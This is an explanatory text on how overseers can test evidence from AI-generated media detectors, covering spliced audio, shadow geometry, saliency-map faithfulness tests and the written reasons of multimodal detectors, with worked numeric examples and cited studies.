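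An overseer who receives a box around an inpainted hedge should ask for the detector's score on the background alone. If that score is just as high, the hedge was not the reason for the verdict, although the box may still correctly mark the inpainted area. The trace across the whole image could also be innocent, because someone may have passed a real photograph through an encoder without changing what it shows.

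A sensor-noise test might still find an edit after the exchange, because the camera's fingerprint should be missing inside the edit. The original background restores the fingerprint everywhere else, so a match over the whole photograph would be falsely reassuring. The median edit in the collection covered about 4% of the picture. In a 12-megapixel photograph, that is the area of a square nearly 700 pixels wide, which is large enough for the more reliable windows if the examiner has reference photographs from the camera.

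### A synthetic phrase in a real recording

For a recording, the overseer receives a time span, such as 3.2 to 3.6 seconds. She can listen to it alone and with the surrounding audio, and check whether the background hum, room echo and rhythm continue across its start and end.

Short spans cause the same problem as small windows. *The PartialSpoof Database and Countermeasures* (2022) tests scoring speech in frames of 20 to 640 milliseconds. *Enhancing Partially Spoofed Audio Localization with Boundary-aware Attention Mechanism* (2024) found the edges of fake segments harder to detect at 20 milliseconds than at 160. *Split and Conquer Partial Deepfake Speech* (Rimon, Gal and Permuter, 2026) gets around this by using two models. One looks for edges every 20 milliseconds, and the other scores each whole segment between them, which gives it more sound to judge.

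An edge shows only that someone joined two pieces of sound, as a radio producer does when cutting out a cough. In *Temporal Anchors and Editing Sensitivity in Partial Speech Spoofing*, Su, Cao and colleagues (2026) inserted 400-millisecond pieces of either genuine or synthetic speech into genuine recordings. Their detector's false-positive rate was 2.9% on unedited speech but 25.6% on the genuine splices, and it missed 9.0% of the synthetic speech. It therefore flagged synthetic speech at roughly 31 times the rate of unedited speech, but at less than 4 times the rate of genuine splices.

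Training on examples of both kinds of splice reduced the false-positive rate on genuine splices to 5.5%, but the detector then missed 22.3% of the synthetic speech. With a much stricter threshold, the training still reduced false positives, and the detector missed about a third of the synthetic speech with or without it. Thresholds also transferred badly. On a collection of Chinese speech, a similar detector wrongly flagged 64% of the genuine frames.

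A genuine splice can deceive as well, for example by removing the word "not". The recording would then be manipulated but not synthetic.

Newer speech editors have the same side effect as image inpainting because they pass the entire recording through a neural codec, which compresses sound into a code and reconstructs it. In *PartialEdit*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on such recordings. Its equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where misses and false flags are equally common, was 0.13% on similar recordings but 27.59% when the researchers pasted only the edited words back into the original sound.

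They also tested whether a detector could locate the edited words. One trained on recordings with untouched surroundings had an error rate of 3.57% on such recordings and 47.14% when the surroundings had passed through the codec. The researchers then trained a second detector, using codec-processed speech as genuine examples and edited recordings with codec-processed surroundings as fakes. Its error rate was 5.30% when the surroundings were codec-processed and 10.73% when they were untouched. An overseer should therefore ask whether the detector's genuine training examples included speech processed the same way as the disputed recording.

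A cited region means less if the entire recording is synthetic. *GRIDEX* (Do, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides the spectrogram of such speech into 16 cells and cites the three that differ most from the genuine version. Those cells can be worth inspecting, but the other 13 are synthetic too.

### Lettering and anatomy

Garbled lettering and impossible anatomy take the least equipment to check. The overseer receives a crop and reads the sign or counts the fingers. She should ask for the crop at its original resolution, with enough of the surroundings to see whose hand it is. Enlarging a small crop can add false detail or blur real detail.

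Heavy compression can turn small letters into nonsense, and motion blur can merge fingers. Phones often combine several exposures, which can duplicate an arm that moved between them. A retouching filter that narrows a waist can bend the door frame behind it. Two people's hands can overlap so that one seems to have six fingers. Another frame from the same moment, or a second photograph of the same sign, will often show whether one of these is the cause.

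People don't always agree about what counts as a flaw. Xiao and colleagues had 12 annotators mark visible flaws in generated pictures, with three rounds of annotation per picture. Three other people rated a sample of the marks and had high confidence in most of them, but disputed a small proportion. The annotators marked only generated pictures, so the collection doesn't show how often they would have found "flaws" in real photographs. An overseer can estimate that by mixing real photographs into the set before marking starts.

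### Shadows that fit no single light

A contradiction between shadows is harder to see, but simple geometry can reveal it. A line drawn from a point on a shadow through the point on the object that cast it leads to the light. If one light illuminates the scene, all such lines must meet at one point in the picture plane, often outside the frame. Farid (2022) notes in *Perspective (In)consistency of Paint by Text* that this holds for both the sun and a desk lamp, whatever surface the shadows fall on, so uneven ground can't explain lines that fail to meet.

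Suppose a photograph 1,000 pixels wide and 700 pixels tall shows four posts in sunlight. An analyst marks the top of each post and the tip of its shadow, measuring coordinates from the bottom left corner of the photograph.

| Post | Shadow tip | Top of post | Step from tip to top |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (100, 100) | (200, 360) | (100, 260) |
| B | (500, 200) | (520, 440) | (20, 240) |
| C | (900, 150) | (840, 400) | (−60, 250) |
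| D | (700, 120) | (790, 380) | (90, 260) |

The lines for A and B meet where

$$(100,100) + t\,(100,260) = (500,200) + u\,(20,240).$$

The horizontal coordinates give $t = 4 + 0.2u$. Substituting this into the vertical coordinates gives $u = 5$ and $t = 5$, so the lines meet at (600, 1400), well above the top of the frame. Five steps from C's shadow tip lead to the same point, so the lines from all three posts give the same position for the sun.

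To measure how far D's line misses, let $(a,b)$ be its step and $(p,q)$ the displacement from its shadow tip to the sun, here $(-100, 1280)$. The perpendicular distance is

$$\frac{|aq - bp|}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}} = \frac{|90 \times 1280 + 260 \times 100|}{\sqrt{90^2+260^2}} \approx 513 \text{ pixels}.$$

Careless marking can't explain a miss that large. Each shadow tip is about five times as far from the sun as from the top of its post, so marking the tip and the top 3 pixels off in opposite directions would move the line about 27 pixels at the sun. D's shadow tip would have to be about 138 pixels further right for D to agree with the others.

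Real marks never line up perfectly, so Farid gives a formula for the point $\mathbf{v}$ with the smallest total squared distance to all the lines:

$$\mathbf{v} = \Big(\sum_i \mathbf{n}_i\mathbf{n}_i^{T}\Big)^{-1}\sum_i \mathbf{n}_i\mathbf{n}_i^{T}\mathbf{p}_i,$$

where $\mathbf{p}_i$ is a point on line $i$ and $\mathbf{n}_i$ is a vector of length 1 perpendicular to the line. For all four posts, the best point is about (671, 954), which still misses the lines by between 35 and 300 pixels. Without D, the misses fall to zero.

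Before accepting the contradiction, the overseer should rule out a second light, which would normally give each object a second shadow. She should also check that each shadow point is paired with the right object point, which is difficult when shadows are blurred. Lens distortion, which bends straight lines, and panorama stitching can both make the lines narrowly miss a common meeting point. If the light is behind the camera, the lines from each object through its shadow meet below the middle of the picture.

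A crop of post D would show nothing wrong, because the evidence is the disagreement between the posts. But an overseer without the file can redo the calculation from eight pairs of coordinates, preferably marked by two people working separately. A multimodal language model's opinion can't replace this calculation. In *Where Did the Light Come From?* (Morita, Kitada and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 correctly identified which of two pictures had the correct shadow 54.1% of the time, compared with 90.9% for people.

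### Finding a flaw and finding none

A well-supported contradiction is strong evidence that the picture is "altered or generated", though it may not show which. Finding no contradiction is much weaker evidence that the picture is authentic, because a careful forger or a good generator may not have left one. The next table assumes that examiners find an apparent contradiction in 1% of authentic photographs. This figure is invented.

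| Share of fakes in which examiners find a contradiction | Finding one favours "altered or generated" by | Finding none favours "authentic" by |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 98 to 1 | 50 to 1 |
| 50% | 50 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 20% | 20 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 5% | 5 to 1 | 1.04 to 1 |

In 2022, generators may have been near the top row for some scenes. Farid analysed 25 pictures by DALL·E-2 of cubes on a sunny pavement and found inconsistent shadows in all of them. In 25 pictures of kitchens, the lines of the floor tiles met correctly at a vanishing point, but the parallel edges of the counter were inconsistent with them. He warned that later generators might learn the geometry. *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!* (2023) trained classifiers to recognise generated pictures from shadows, line segments or perspective alone. These classifiers can also pick up geometric errors, but their scores don't give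 an overseer a contradiction to work through.

It is unclear how far down the table current generators have moved. *ControlVP* (2025) reports that SDXL, PixArt and similar models, since overtaken by newer ones, still had trouble with vanishing points. Morita and colleagues found that an image generator asked to draw a missing shadow often got the general direction right, but that is easier than making every line meet at one point. *ControlVP* also lets a user correct the vanishing points in a generated picture, so a forger can remove this kind of evidence.

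As generators improve, apparent contradictions become weaker evidence because a larger share of them will have innocent causes, so ruling out lens distortion and mistaken pairings becomes more important. Running many checks also adds false alarms. If ten independent checks each wrongly flag about 1% of authentic photographs, together they will flag nearly 10%. An examiner who reports one contradiction should therefore also list the checks that showed none.

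## Testing whether a heatmap shows what the detector used

To check a heatmap, an overseer needs to run the detector or have someone run it for her, because a heatmap is a claim about the detector. One of the tests also involves changing the detector. She needs neither step to check a contradiction between shadows, which she can do without knowing how any detector works.

### How three methods produce a map

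Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture. Each filter in a late layer produces a coarse grid, called a feature map, of how strongly it responded at each place. Grad-CAM estimates how much the score for "generated" would rise if each feature map became slightly stronger, and uses these figures as weights:

$$M = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k w_k A^k\Big), \qquad w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}},$$

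where $A^k$ is feature map number $k$, $Z$ is its number of cells and $S$ is the score. Software then enlarges the result to fit the picture. If the picture is 224 pixels wide and the grid is 7 × 7, each cell covers 32 pixels, so a smooth red patch over an ear may come from a single cell.

Integrated Gradients compares the disputed file $x$ with a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of evidence, often a black image. It changes the baseline into the file in small steps and adds up the effect of each pixel $i$ on the score $F$:

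$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients and showed that the attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. If a detector $F$ gives the black image $x'$ a score of 0.02 and the disputed picture $x$ a score of 0.97, the attributions add up to 0.95.

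Completeness fixes the total attribution but not how to divide it among the inputs. In one of their examples, the score is the smaller of two inputs, which rise from 0 and 0 to 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives the first input all the credit, while a method based on Shapley values, a game-theory rule for dividing credit, gives each input half. The attributions also depend on the baseline. With a black baseline, every black pixel gets an attribution of zero because $x_i - x'_i$ is zero, even if the detector relied on a black coat.

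Occlusion, which Yang and colleagues used, covers one patch at a time and records how far the score falls. It needs no access to the detector's internals. When the evidence is redundant, covering any one patch leaves the score almost unchanged, so the map is nearly blank even though each patch alone would support the verdict.

Software often stretches a heatmap's values to fill the colour scale. A map whose values run only from 0.500 to 0.501 can then appear to have a vivid hot spot, so an overseer should ask for the raw numbers.

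### Randomising the weights

A network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If an analyst replaces the weights with random numbers and the heatmap hardly changes, the map can't be showing what the detector learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) ran this test layer by layer, starting at the output. Maps from Grad-CAM and plain gradients changed, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, did not. The Guided Backpropagation maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

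The result for Integrated Gradients depended on how the researchers compared the maps. The outline of a bird was still recognisable after they randomised several layers, but the positive and negative signs stopped matching the original map almost as soon as the top layers were random. Integrated Gradients multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$, which copies some of the picture's structure onto the map, so an overlay that shows only the size of each attribution may look sensible because it resembles the photograph.

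A map can also pass this test for the wrong reason. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights may make a network's output less smooth, which adds noise to its gradients. That noise would change the map whether or not it had been accurate. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) treats low similarity between the maps before and after randomisation as evidence that its maps show what the model sees, but the test can only establish that the maps depend on the weights.

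### Comparing several methods

Different methods can produce different heatmaps for the same detector, which a single map would not reveal. *What Does an Audio Deepfake Detector Focus on?* (Grinberg, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) applied four methods to the same speech detector. For one recording, DeepSHAP highlighted mainly the parts without speech, while GradientSHAP highlighted the speech. Both methods estimate Shapley values, but one used genuine recordings as its baseline and the other used zeros. The four methods also gave different results across a whole dataset.

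Agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it may seem. In May 2026, Poletti and colleagues compared 16 methods on detectors of AI-generated images. Eight related methods, including Grad-CAM, produced maps with cosine similarity scores close to or above 0.8. Most of these eight weight a network's feature maps in slightly different ways, so they can share a mistake. Cosine similarity can also be high by chance. Two unrelated maps whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 score 0.75.

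Poletti and colleagues then looked for the methods that best matched human judgment. They asked 100 people to mark one or two suspicious points on generated images and combined the points into maps. When they grouped the points by the reasons people gave, the best combination of method and detector for each reason had an average similarity to people's maps of between 0.18 (for odd backgrounds) and 0.43 (for the presence of a famous person). Typical combinations scored lower.

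This comparison measures plausibility. Poletti and colleagues assume faithfulness because, they say, the methods' original publications had "thoroughly established" it. But Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that they could not think of an experiment that separated flaws in the map from flaws in the model or side effects of altering the picture. They instead chose their method for the mathematical rules it satisfies.

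### Removing marked parts, or keeping only those

A deletion curve shows how the detector's score changes as an analyst removes parts of a file, starting with those the heatmap ranks highest. The reverse test keeps only the highest-ranked parts. Both tests need a comparison with random parts of the same size and shape.

The next table shows what to expect from an accurate map in the three invented cases from earlier. In each, a generated image has 10,000 patches, and the analyst removes or keeps 1% of them.

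| Evidence | Remove the marked 1% | Remove a random 1% | Keep only the marked 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local: one patch shifted by 10 | Verdict lost | Verdict nearly always survives | Verdict survives |
| Redundant: every patch shifted by 3 | Verdict survives | Verdict survives | Verdict survives |
| Thin: every patch shifted by 0.05 | Verdict usually lost | Score barely changes | Looks generated, but so would an authentic image |

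When the evidence is local, the curve for marked parts drops immediately and the random curve usually stays level. When the evidence is redundant, both curves stay level for a long time. In the example, the verdict stays the same even after the analyst removes the highest-scoring 80% of patches, so a level curve is no evidence against the map.

A patch-removal test is easiest to misread when the evidence is spread thinly across the file. Suppose a typical generated image has a log-likelihood ratio of 12.5. Removing 100 random patches lowers the ratio by about 0.1, while removing the 100 highest-scoring patches lowers it by about 13.5 and reverses the verdict. The heatmap is faithful, since those patches did raise the score most. But removing the 100 highest-scoring patches from an authentic image lowers its ratio by almost as much, about 13.2, so the analyst should plot the same curves for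 authentic files.

An analyst who removes parts of a picture also has to replace them with something, and Sundararajan and colleagues warn that the score may fall only because the altered picture is unlike anything the network was trained on. *Towards Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods for Deepfake Detection* (Tsigos, Apostolidis and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which blanking or blurring parts of a face could even make a detector more accurate. Tsigos and colleagues instead searched for small changes within the regions the heatmap marked that would turn a "fake" verdict into "real". This test shows where a detector is easy to mislead, but the detector may have based its original verdict on other parts of the picture.

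Grinberg and colleagues replaced between 10% and 90% of each recording with noise and measured their speech detector's errors. The detector's training data had also included noise. If a heatmap accurately ranks moments by how much the detector used them, replacing the highest-ranked moments should cause many errors, and replacing the lowest-ranked should cause few.

| Method | Error score, highest-ranked moments replaced | Error score, lowest-ranked moments replaced |
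|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 9.9 | 7.1 |
| GradientSHAP | 24.2 | 6.7 |
| DeepSHAP | 15.4 | 10.6 |
| GATR, their own method | 14.6 | 2.2 |

GradientSHAP did best on one half of the test and GATR on the other. On partly synthetic recordings, GradientSHAP was the only method that gave more weight to the genuine stretches than to the synthetic ones. These results can all be correct, because a detector may depend on moments that contain no synthetic speech. Grinberg and colleagues chose GATR because it did best on most of their measures.

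Buck, Cosma and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI*, removed frequency bands from recordings of machines and measured how a fault detector's output changed. Occlusion maps matched these changes best, and gradient-based maps often failed to. Occlusion had an advantage because it is also a removal test. They also retrained the detector after each removal. If two bands contain the same clue, a retrained detector can switch from one to the other, and neither will seem important even if the original detector relied on one of them.

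### Comparing maps of matched files

Another test uses pairs of files, one authentic and the other generated or edited to match it. The analyst draws the two heatmaps on the same colour scale. If the face is equally red in both, the redness may only reflect that the picture contains a face.

The closest pairs of images differ in one known place. In Nebioglu and colleagues' inpainting exchange, for example, the edited picture keeps the original pixels everywhere outside the mask. If the detector recognises the inserted hedge, the heatmaps for the two pictures should differ most there, though a transformer or a coarse feature map can spread the difference further. Xiao and colleagues made looser pairs by generating images from captions of real photographs. These pairs match in subject but not in layout, so a fair comparison needs many of them.

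When the evidence is spread thinly across the file, two heatmaps will look like the same random speckle even if both are accurate. But in the earlier example, their average scores differ by about 3.5 times the standard error of the difference, so the analyst should compare the averages as well as the pictures.

Tsigos and colleagues point out a further problem with heatmaps for the verdict "authentic". Such a map marks certain regions as unmanipulated, although an authentic picture is unmanipulated everywhere. An overseer could easily think the unmarked regions are suspicious.

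### What attributions cannot tell an overseer

An overseer may want to use a heatmap to predict whether retouching an area would change the verdict. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that many common methods can't reliably support such predictions. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is complete here if its attributions add up to the difference between the file's score and the average score of the baseline. It is linear if, when the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

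An invented example with one feature shows the difficulty. The feature is the strength of some trace, which is 0 in the baseline and 1 in the disputed file. Detector A's score rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the trace strengthens to 1, and keeps rising beyond that. Detector B's score also starts at 0, but it rises to 1.5 at a strength of 0.5 and then falls, passing 1 at a strength of 1. Completeness requires an attribution of 1 for both detectors, but making the trace slightly stronger would raise A's score and lower B's. A third detector's score could rise and then fall back to 0 at a strength of 1. The trace's attribution would then be 0, even though the score is changing steeply at that point.

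The theorem extends this to files with many features. Suppose a user wants to tell from an attribution whether the score rises or falls as a feature increases. Let sensitivity be her chance of recognising a fall and specificity her chance of recognising a rise, each for the least favourable detector. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Tossing a coin does equally well, scoring 0.5 on both. The result holds only if the baseline extends beyond the file's immediate neighbourhood and the family of models is flexible enough to behave differently there. Ordinary neural networks usually meet the second condition.

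This is a worst case, and knowing more about how a detector was trained might help. But even for a family of very simple curves, the sign of the attribution was wrong between a quarter and a half of the time. In experiments on trained image networks, every method tested was close to guessing about the effects of single pixels, including plain gradients, which can be reliable for extremely small changes. An overseer usually asks about regions much larger than a single pixel, and those experiments don't show how well maps work at that scale.

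Mathematical rules can't settle which map to trust either. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that other researchers found counterexamples to the original claims that Integrated Gradients was unique. The paper gives several sets of rules that only Integrated Gradients satisfies, but an overseer would still need a reason to think those rules fit her question.

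Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and running the model many times. To find out whether retouching the sky would change a verdict, an analyst can retouch it in many realistic ways and record the scores.

### Whether detectors use visible flaws

In January 2026, Xiao and colleagues published X-AIGD, a benchmark for testing whether detectors rely on flaws that people can see. Annotators outlined 18,202 flaws, pixel by pixel, in images from 13 generators. The researchers made heatmaps for seven existing detectors and kept the parts with values above 0.5. They compared these parts with the outlined flaws using intersection over union, which is the area where the two overlap divided by the total area they cover.

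| Detector | Accuracy | Overlap with marked flaws |
|---|---|---|
| DRCT-ConvB | 82.5% | 9.0% |
| CoDE | 76.5% | 2.9% |
| Gram-Net | 62.7% | 5.8% |
| DRCT-CLIP | 53.0% | 0.7% |
| FatFormer | 52.1% | 0.5% |
| UnivFD | 50.2% | 0.4% |
| CNNSpot | 48.6% | 0.9% |

The last four detectors performed close to chance, so their maps give little evidence of what a successful detector uses. Even for the best detector, the low overlap could come from how the map was drawn. If a highlighted region is ten times as large as the flaw inside it, the overlap is only 10%, even if the detector used only the flaw.

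Comparing detectors' accuracy avoids this problem because it doesn't use heatmaps. If a detector relied on visible flaws, it should be more accurate on generated images that have them. The seven detectors were not consistently more accurate on those images than on generated images without visible flaws.

The researchers also trained new networks. One trained only to give verdicts reached 89.3% accuracy, and one trained to give verdicts and mark flaws together reached 89.1%. A third, trained first to mark flaws and then fully retrained to give verdicts, reached 89.9%. When the researchers instead kept what a network had learned from marking flaws and trained only a final linear step for the verdict, accuracy was 82.1%. The features learned from marking flaws are therefore useful, but networks trained on verdicts in the ordinary way learn to use other evidence that works better.

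The network trained for both tasks could locate many flaws, with an overlap of 27.3%. The heatmap for its verdict overlapped the same flaws by only 4.8%, compared with 8.8% for the network trained on verdicts alone. The 4.8% depends on the mapping method, but it is consistent with the accuracy results, which do not depend on that method.

Xiao and colleagues also tried to make a detector use the flaws by penalising it during training when its attention map differed from the marked regions. Accuracy rose from 85.7% to 87.1% on their own images and from 69.1% to 72.1% on another collection, but hardly changed on two more. With a different training setup, it rose by 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points on all four collections. Using random regions instead of flaws lowered accuracy on three of the four, so the position of the flaws mattered.

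The overlap between the detector's map and the flaws rose from 0.5% to 14.0%. This is weak evidence that the detector had come to rely on the flaws, because training had rewarded it for producing a similar map. A more direct test would be to repair only the flaws in a picture and compare the fall in the score with the fall after similar repairs elsewhere.

### Three speech detectors and their cues

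*What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues, Brno University of Technology, June 2026) followed its maps with this kind of removal test. It examined three detectors, with equal error rates of 4.06%, 5.26% and 3.98%. All three use WavLM, a pretrained model that converts speech into frames about 20 milliseconds apart. The researchers applied Integrated Gradients to these frames, using an average frame of genuine speech as the baseline, and summed the attributions within each frame.

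Three researchers spent about 40 hours labelling the moments that the heatmaps marked most strongly in 100 recordings. The detector AASIST often responded to silence and background noise, CA-MHFA to individual speech sounds, and SLS to word boundaries and missing frequencies. An explanation that fits one detector can therefore be wrong for another, even if both detectors classify the recording correctly.

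To check the role of silence, the researchers replaced 90% of each silent frame's content with an average frame of genuine silence, across the full test set. At AASIST's original threshold, the share of synthetic recordings accepted as genuine rose from 4.06% to 99.99%. But its equal error rate, which is calculated after resetting the threshold, rose only from 4.06% to 5.08%.

Both figures can be true because masking moved nearly all the scores in the same direction. Suppose synthetic recordings score about 2, genuine ones score about −2, and the detector flags anything above 0. If masking lowers every score by 10, synthetic recordings score about −8 and all pass as genuine. But genuine ones now score about −12, so a threshold of −10 separates the two groups as well as before.

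Silence therefore had a large effect on AASIST's scores, but what remained was nearly enough to tell synthetic speech from genuine. Testing only at the fixed threshold would have suggested that almost all the evidence was in the silence. But a new threshold would not help if a forger could make this change to synthetic recordings alone, because genuine recordings would keep their old scores. The study doesn't show that a forger could do this, since the researchers changed the frames inside the detector and not the sound.

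CA-MHFA's equal error rate barely changed when Staněk and colleagues masked silence, which fits its map. Their test of smoothing over the loudest speech frames fits less well, because CA-MHFA's equal error rate fell slightly, from 5.26% to 5.17%, while AASIST's rose to 17.81%. They suggest that AASIST treated the smoothing as a sign of synthesis and that CA-MHFA relied on other consonants and word boundaries instead. The first explanation is doubtful. If AASIST had mainly treated the smoothing as a sign of synthesis, it should have accepted fewer synthetic recordings at the original threshold, but the share it accepted rose from 4.06% to 22.41%. The second is possible if the evidence in speech sounds is redundant, or if the loudest frames didn't include the consonants CA-MHFA used.

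The number of recordings matters too, because a heatmap may be faithful for one recording without showing what the detector usually relies on. Grinberg and colleagues tested an earlier suggestion, based on 100 recordings, that artifacts may lie in prominent vowels. Their method ranked unstressed vowels highest on one dataset of synthetic speech and ranked all kinds of vowels about equally on another.

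### Whether a frame's score belongs to that moment

WavLM's frames also mix information from different times, because WavLM is a transformer, a network that uses attention to combine information from across its input. The frame at 3.2 seconds starts with a short slice of sound, but by the later layers it can also contain information about a breath at 1 second or a cut at 5 seconds. A high attribution for that frame shows that its contents raised the score, but those contents may have come from another moment.

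This complicates the silence test, because frames of speech may already contain information about the silence around them, and the researchers left those frames unchanged. Some of the evidence that remained after masking could therefore have come from silence. The 10% of each silent frame that they kept could also have contributed.

Image heatmaps have the same problem. Grad-CAM assumes that each position in a feature map corresponds to one part of the picture, so for transformers Xiao and colleagues used a method that follows attention through the network instead. The overseer still needs a removal test to know whether the marked area affected the detector's output.

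For a recording, the analyst should alter the sound itself at 3.2 seconds, run the whole detector again, and compare the result with equally long alterations elsewhere. She should also leave 3.2 seconds untouched and alter distant parts of the recording. If these distant alterations greatly change the attribution at 3.2 seconds, listening to that moment alone won't reveal everything that produced the attribution.

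## Testing the boxes and written reasons that language models give

Software calculates a heatmap from a detector's internal numbers, but a written reason has no such link to the verdict. When a multimodal language model writes that the light on a boat doesn't match its surroundings, it generates that sentence word by word, like any other text. It writes the coordinates of a box the same way. An overseer therefore needs to know what the model's training rewarded, and whether someone who hasn't seen the verdict would find anything wrong inside the box.

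### How a detector learns to give reasons

Developers usually start with a general multimodal language model and train it further on pictures, each paired with a verdict and a description of flaws. Training makes every word of this target text more probable. If $x$ is the picture, $v$ the correct verdict and $w_1,\dots,w_T$ the words of the description, and the verdict comes first, training minimises

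$$-\log P(v \mid x) \; - \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(w_t \mid x, v, w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}).$$

The first term rewards a correct verdict and the second rewards imitating the description, but neither rewards the model for describing what led it to the verdict. A model could reach its verdict from faint noise and still score well on the second term by learning that, for portraits, remarks about smooth skin often follow the word "fake".

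In some systems the explanation can't have influenced the verdict, because one network decides and a language model then explains the decision. Hopf, Wu and Timofte (2026) point out in *Specialist-Generalist Fusion with Outcome-Supervised Rationales for Deepfake Detection* that many detectors with explanations work this way.

The descriptions used for training often come from another language model. Xiao and colleagues compare ten datasets with annotated flaws. Multimodal language models wrote all the annotations in two of them, FakeClue and the MMFR-Dataset, and some in two more. A model that has the answer in advance can produce a reason for any file, even one with no visible flaw. GPT-5.5 had the answer in advance when it wrote training examples for the text detector TELL. People can filter out bad reasons, as the annotators who reviewed the boxes for Defake-o3 did, but this is slow and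 expensive.

Xiao and colleagues suspect that model-written training data explains the vague reasons they found in two of these detectors, FakeVLM and FakeReasoning. FakeVLM called a picture of a woman in a café fake because of "underlying characteristic inconsistencies in its features". It gave almost the same reason for a picture of a rowboat on a lake, and neither reason names anything an overseer could look for.

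More specific reasons can be just as unhelpful. FakeVLM labelled a picture of a box for an iPad case fake because the edges were too perfect, while FakeReasoning labelled it real because the edges were smooth and well defined. FakeReasoning also cited mismatched lighting as a sign that the rowboat was fake, but in one example from Hopf and colleagues, their detector cited very consistent lighting as a possible sign of AI generation. If both count as signs, a detector can cite the lighting in any picture as evidence that it is fake.

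### Changing the reasons without changing the verdict

*Omni-Fake* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a result suggesting that a detector's written reasons do not determine its verdicts. The detector handles images, video and sound, and gives a verdict, a box or time span, and a written reason. The researchers first trained it on examples and then used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to the same question and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. When they removed the parts of the score related to explanations, the written reasons became much less similar to the reference explanations, but detection hardly changed. If the reasons determined the verdicts, detection should have changed more.

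This result is difficult to interpret because they give no figures for it, and their published score has no term for the explanation:

$$r = 0.3\,r_{\text{format}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{verdict}} + 1.0\,r_{\text{box}} + 1.0\,r_{\text{time}}.$$

Under this formula, two properly formatted answers with the same verdict and the same box get the same score, regardless of their reasons. Li and colleagues may have removed the terms for boxes and time spans, or an unpublished term. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly shapes the reasons rather than the verdicts. But in their comparison, adding the whole reinforcement stage raised accuracy by 3.7 to 6.4 percentage points, depending on the type of media.

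The experiments by Hopf and colleagues have clearer controls. Their detector combines a network already trained on deepfakes with a language model's own image encoder. They first trained it to answer only yes or no. In a second stage, they trained it to write a reason before its answer, scoring only the format and whether the answer was right, with no reference reasons. The next table compares this second stage with several alternatives. Each score in the table is the probability that the detector rates a random fake as more likely to be fake than a random real image.

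| Second stage of training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 93.32% |
| Reason first, then answer | 93.50% |
| Answer first, then reason | 93.23% |
| Empty reason, then answer | 93.28% |
| More yes-or-no training | 93.03% |

Learning to write reasons made almost no difference to detection. The score rose in five of six repeated runs, but if rises and falls were equally likely, at least five rises would occur about 11% of the time. Hopf and colleagues call the gain inconclusive.

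All of these scores come from tests in which the detector answered yes or no without writing a reason. When it wrote a reason first, its score fell to 81.63%. The researchers attribute the drop to the detector's probabilities, which are almost always close to 0 or 100% once it has written a reason and so no longer separate doubtful cases from clear ones. They don't report how many verdicts changed. An overseer who receives a written reason should therefore ask for an error rate measured while the detector was writing reasons, since the published rate may come from tests without them.

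### Which flaws language models can identify

A language model can't give good reasons if it can't recognise flaws. In an appendix, Xiao and colleagues report asking five general models to find seven kinds of flaw in generated pictures and draw boxes around them. Most of the boxes were so inaccurate that the researchers ignored their positions and counted any box as a claim that the picture contained that kind of flaw. They scored the claims with F1, which is high only if most of a model's claims are right and the model also finds most of the pictures with the flaw.

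| Kind of flaw | Guessing | GPT-4o | Four other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 29.9 | 9.3 | 5.0 to 32.9 |
| Edges and shapes | 56.7 | 59.5 | 5.3 to 71.1 |
| Letters and symbols | 30.6 | 91.7 | 28.7 to 49.0 |
| Colour | 9.4 | 0.0 | 7.8 to 14.6 |
| Structure of objects | 49.1 | 40.5 | 26.7 to 52.6 |
| Common sense | 19.2 | 32.3 | 11.7 to 18.7 |
| Physics | 12.0 | 9.1 | 12.2 to 17.1 |

Most of these scores are close to guessing or below it. The 71.1 for edges and shapes looks better than it is. If the guessing score comes from answering "yes" half the time, about 65% of the pictures have such a flaw, and always answering "yes" would score about 79. GPT-4o did much better on letters and symbols, scoring 91.7 where always answering "yes" would score only about 36. An overseer therefore had good grounds to take GPT-4o's remarks about garbled lettering seriously, but not its remarks about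 texture, colour or physics.

Training directly on the annotated flaws also helped mostly with lettering. After Xiao and colleagues rewarded one of the other models, Qwen2.5-VL, for accurate boxes, its score for locating flawed symbols rose from 18.8 to 31.5, but its scores for every other kind of flaw stayed below 4.

Models built to explain their verdicts had different problems. FakeVLM correctly identified 98.9% of generated images but only 43.7% of real ones. Because it flagged more than half of the real images as generated, a flag is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of only about 1.8 in favour of generation. A verdict of "real" was much stronger evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 40 in favour of authenticity. FakeReasoning tended to call images real instead, correctly identifying 81.2% of real images but only 39.7% of generated ones.

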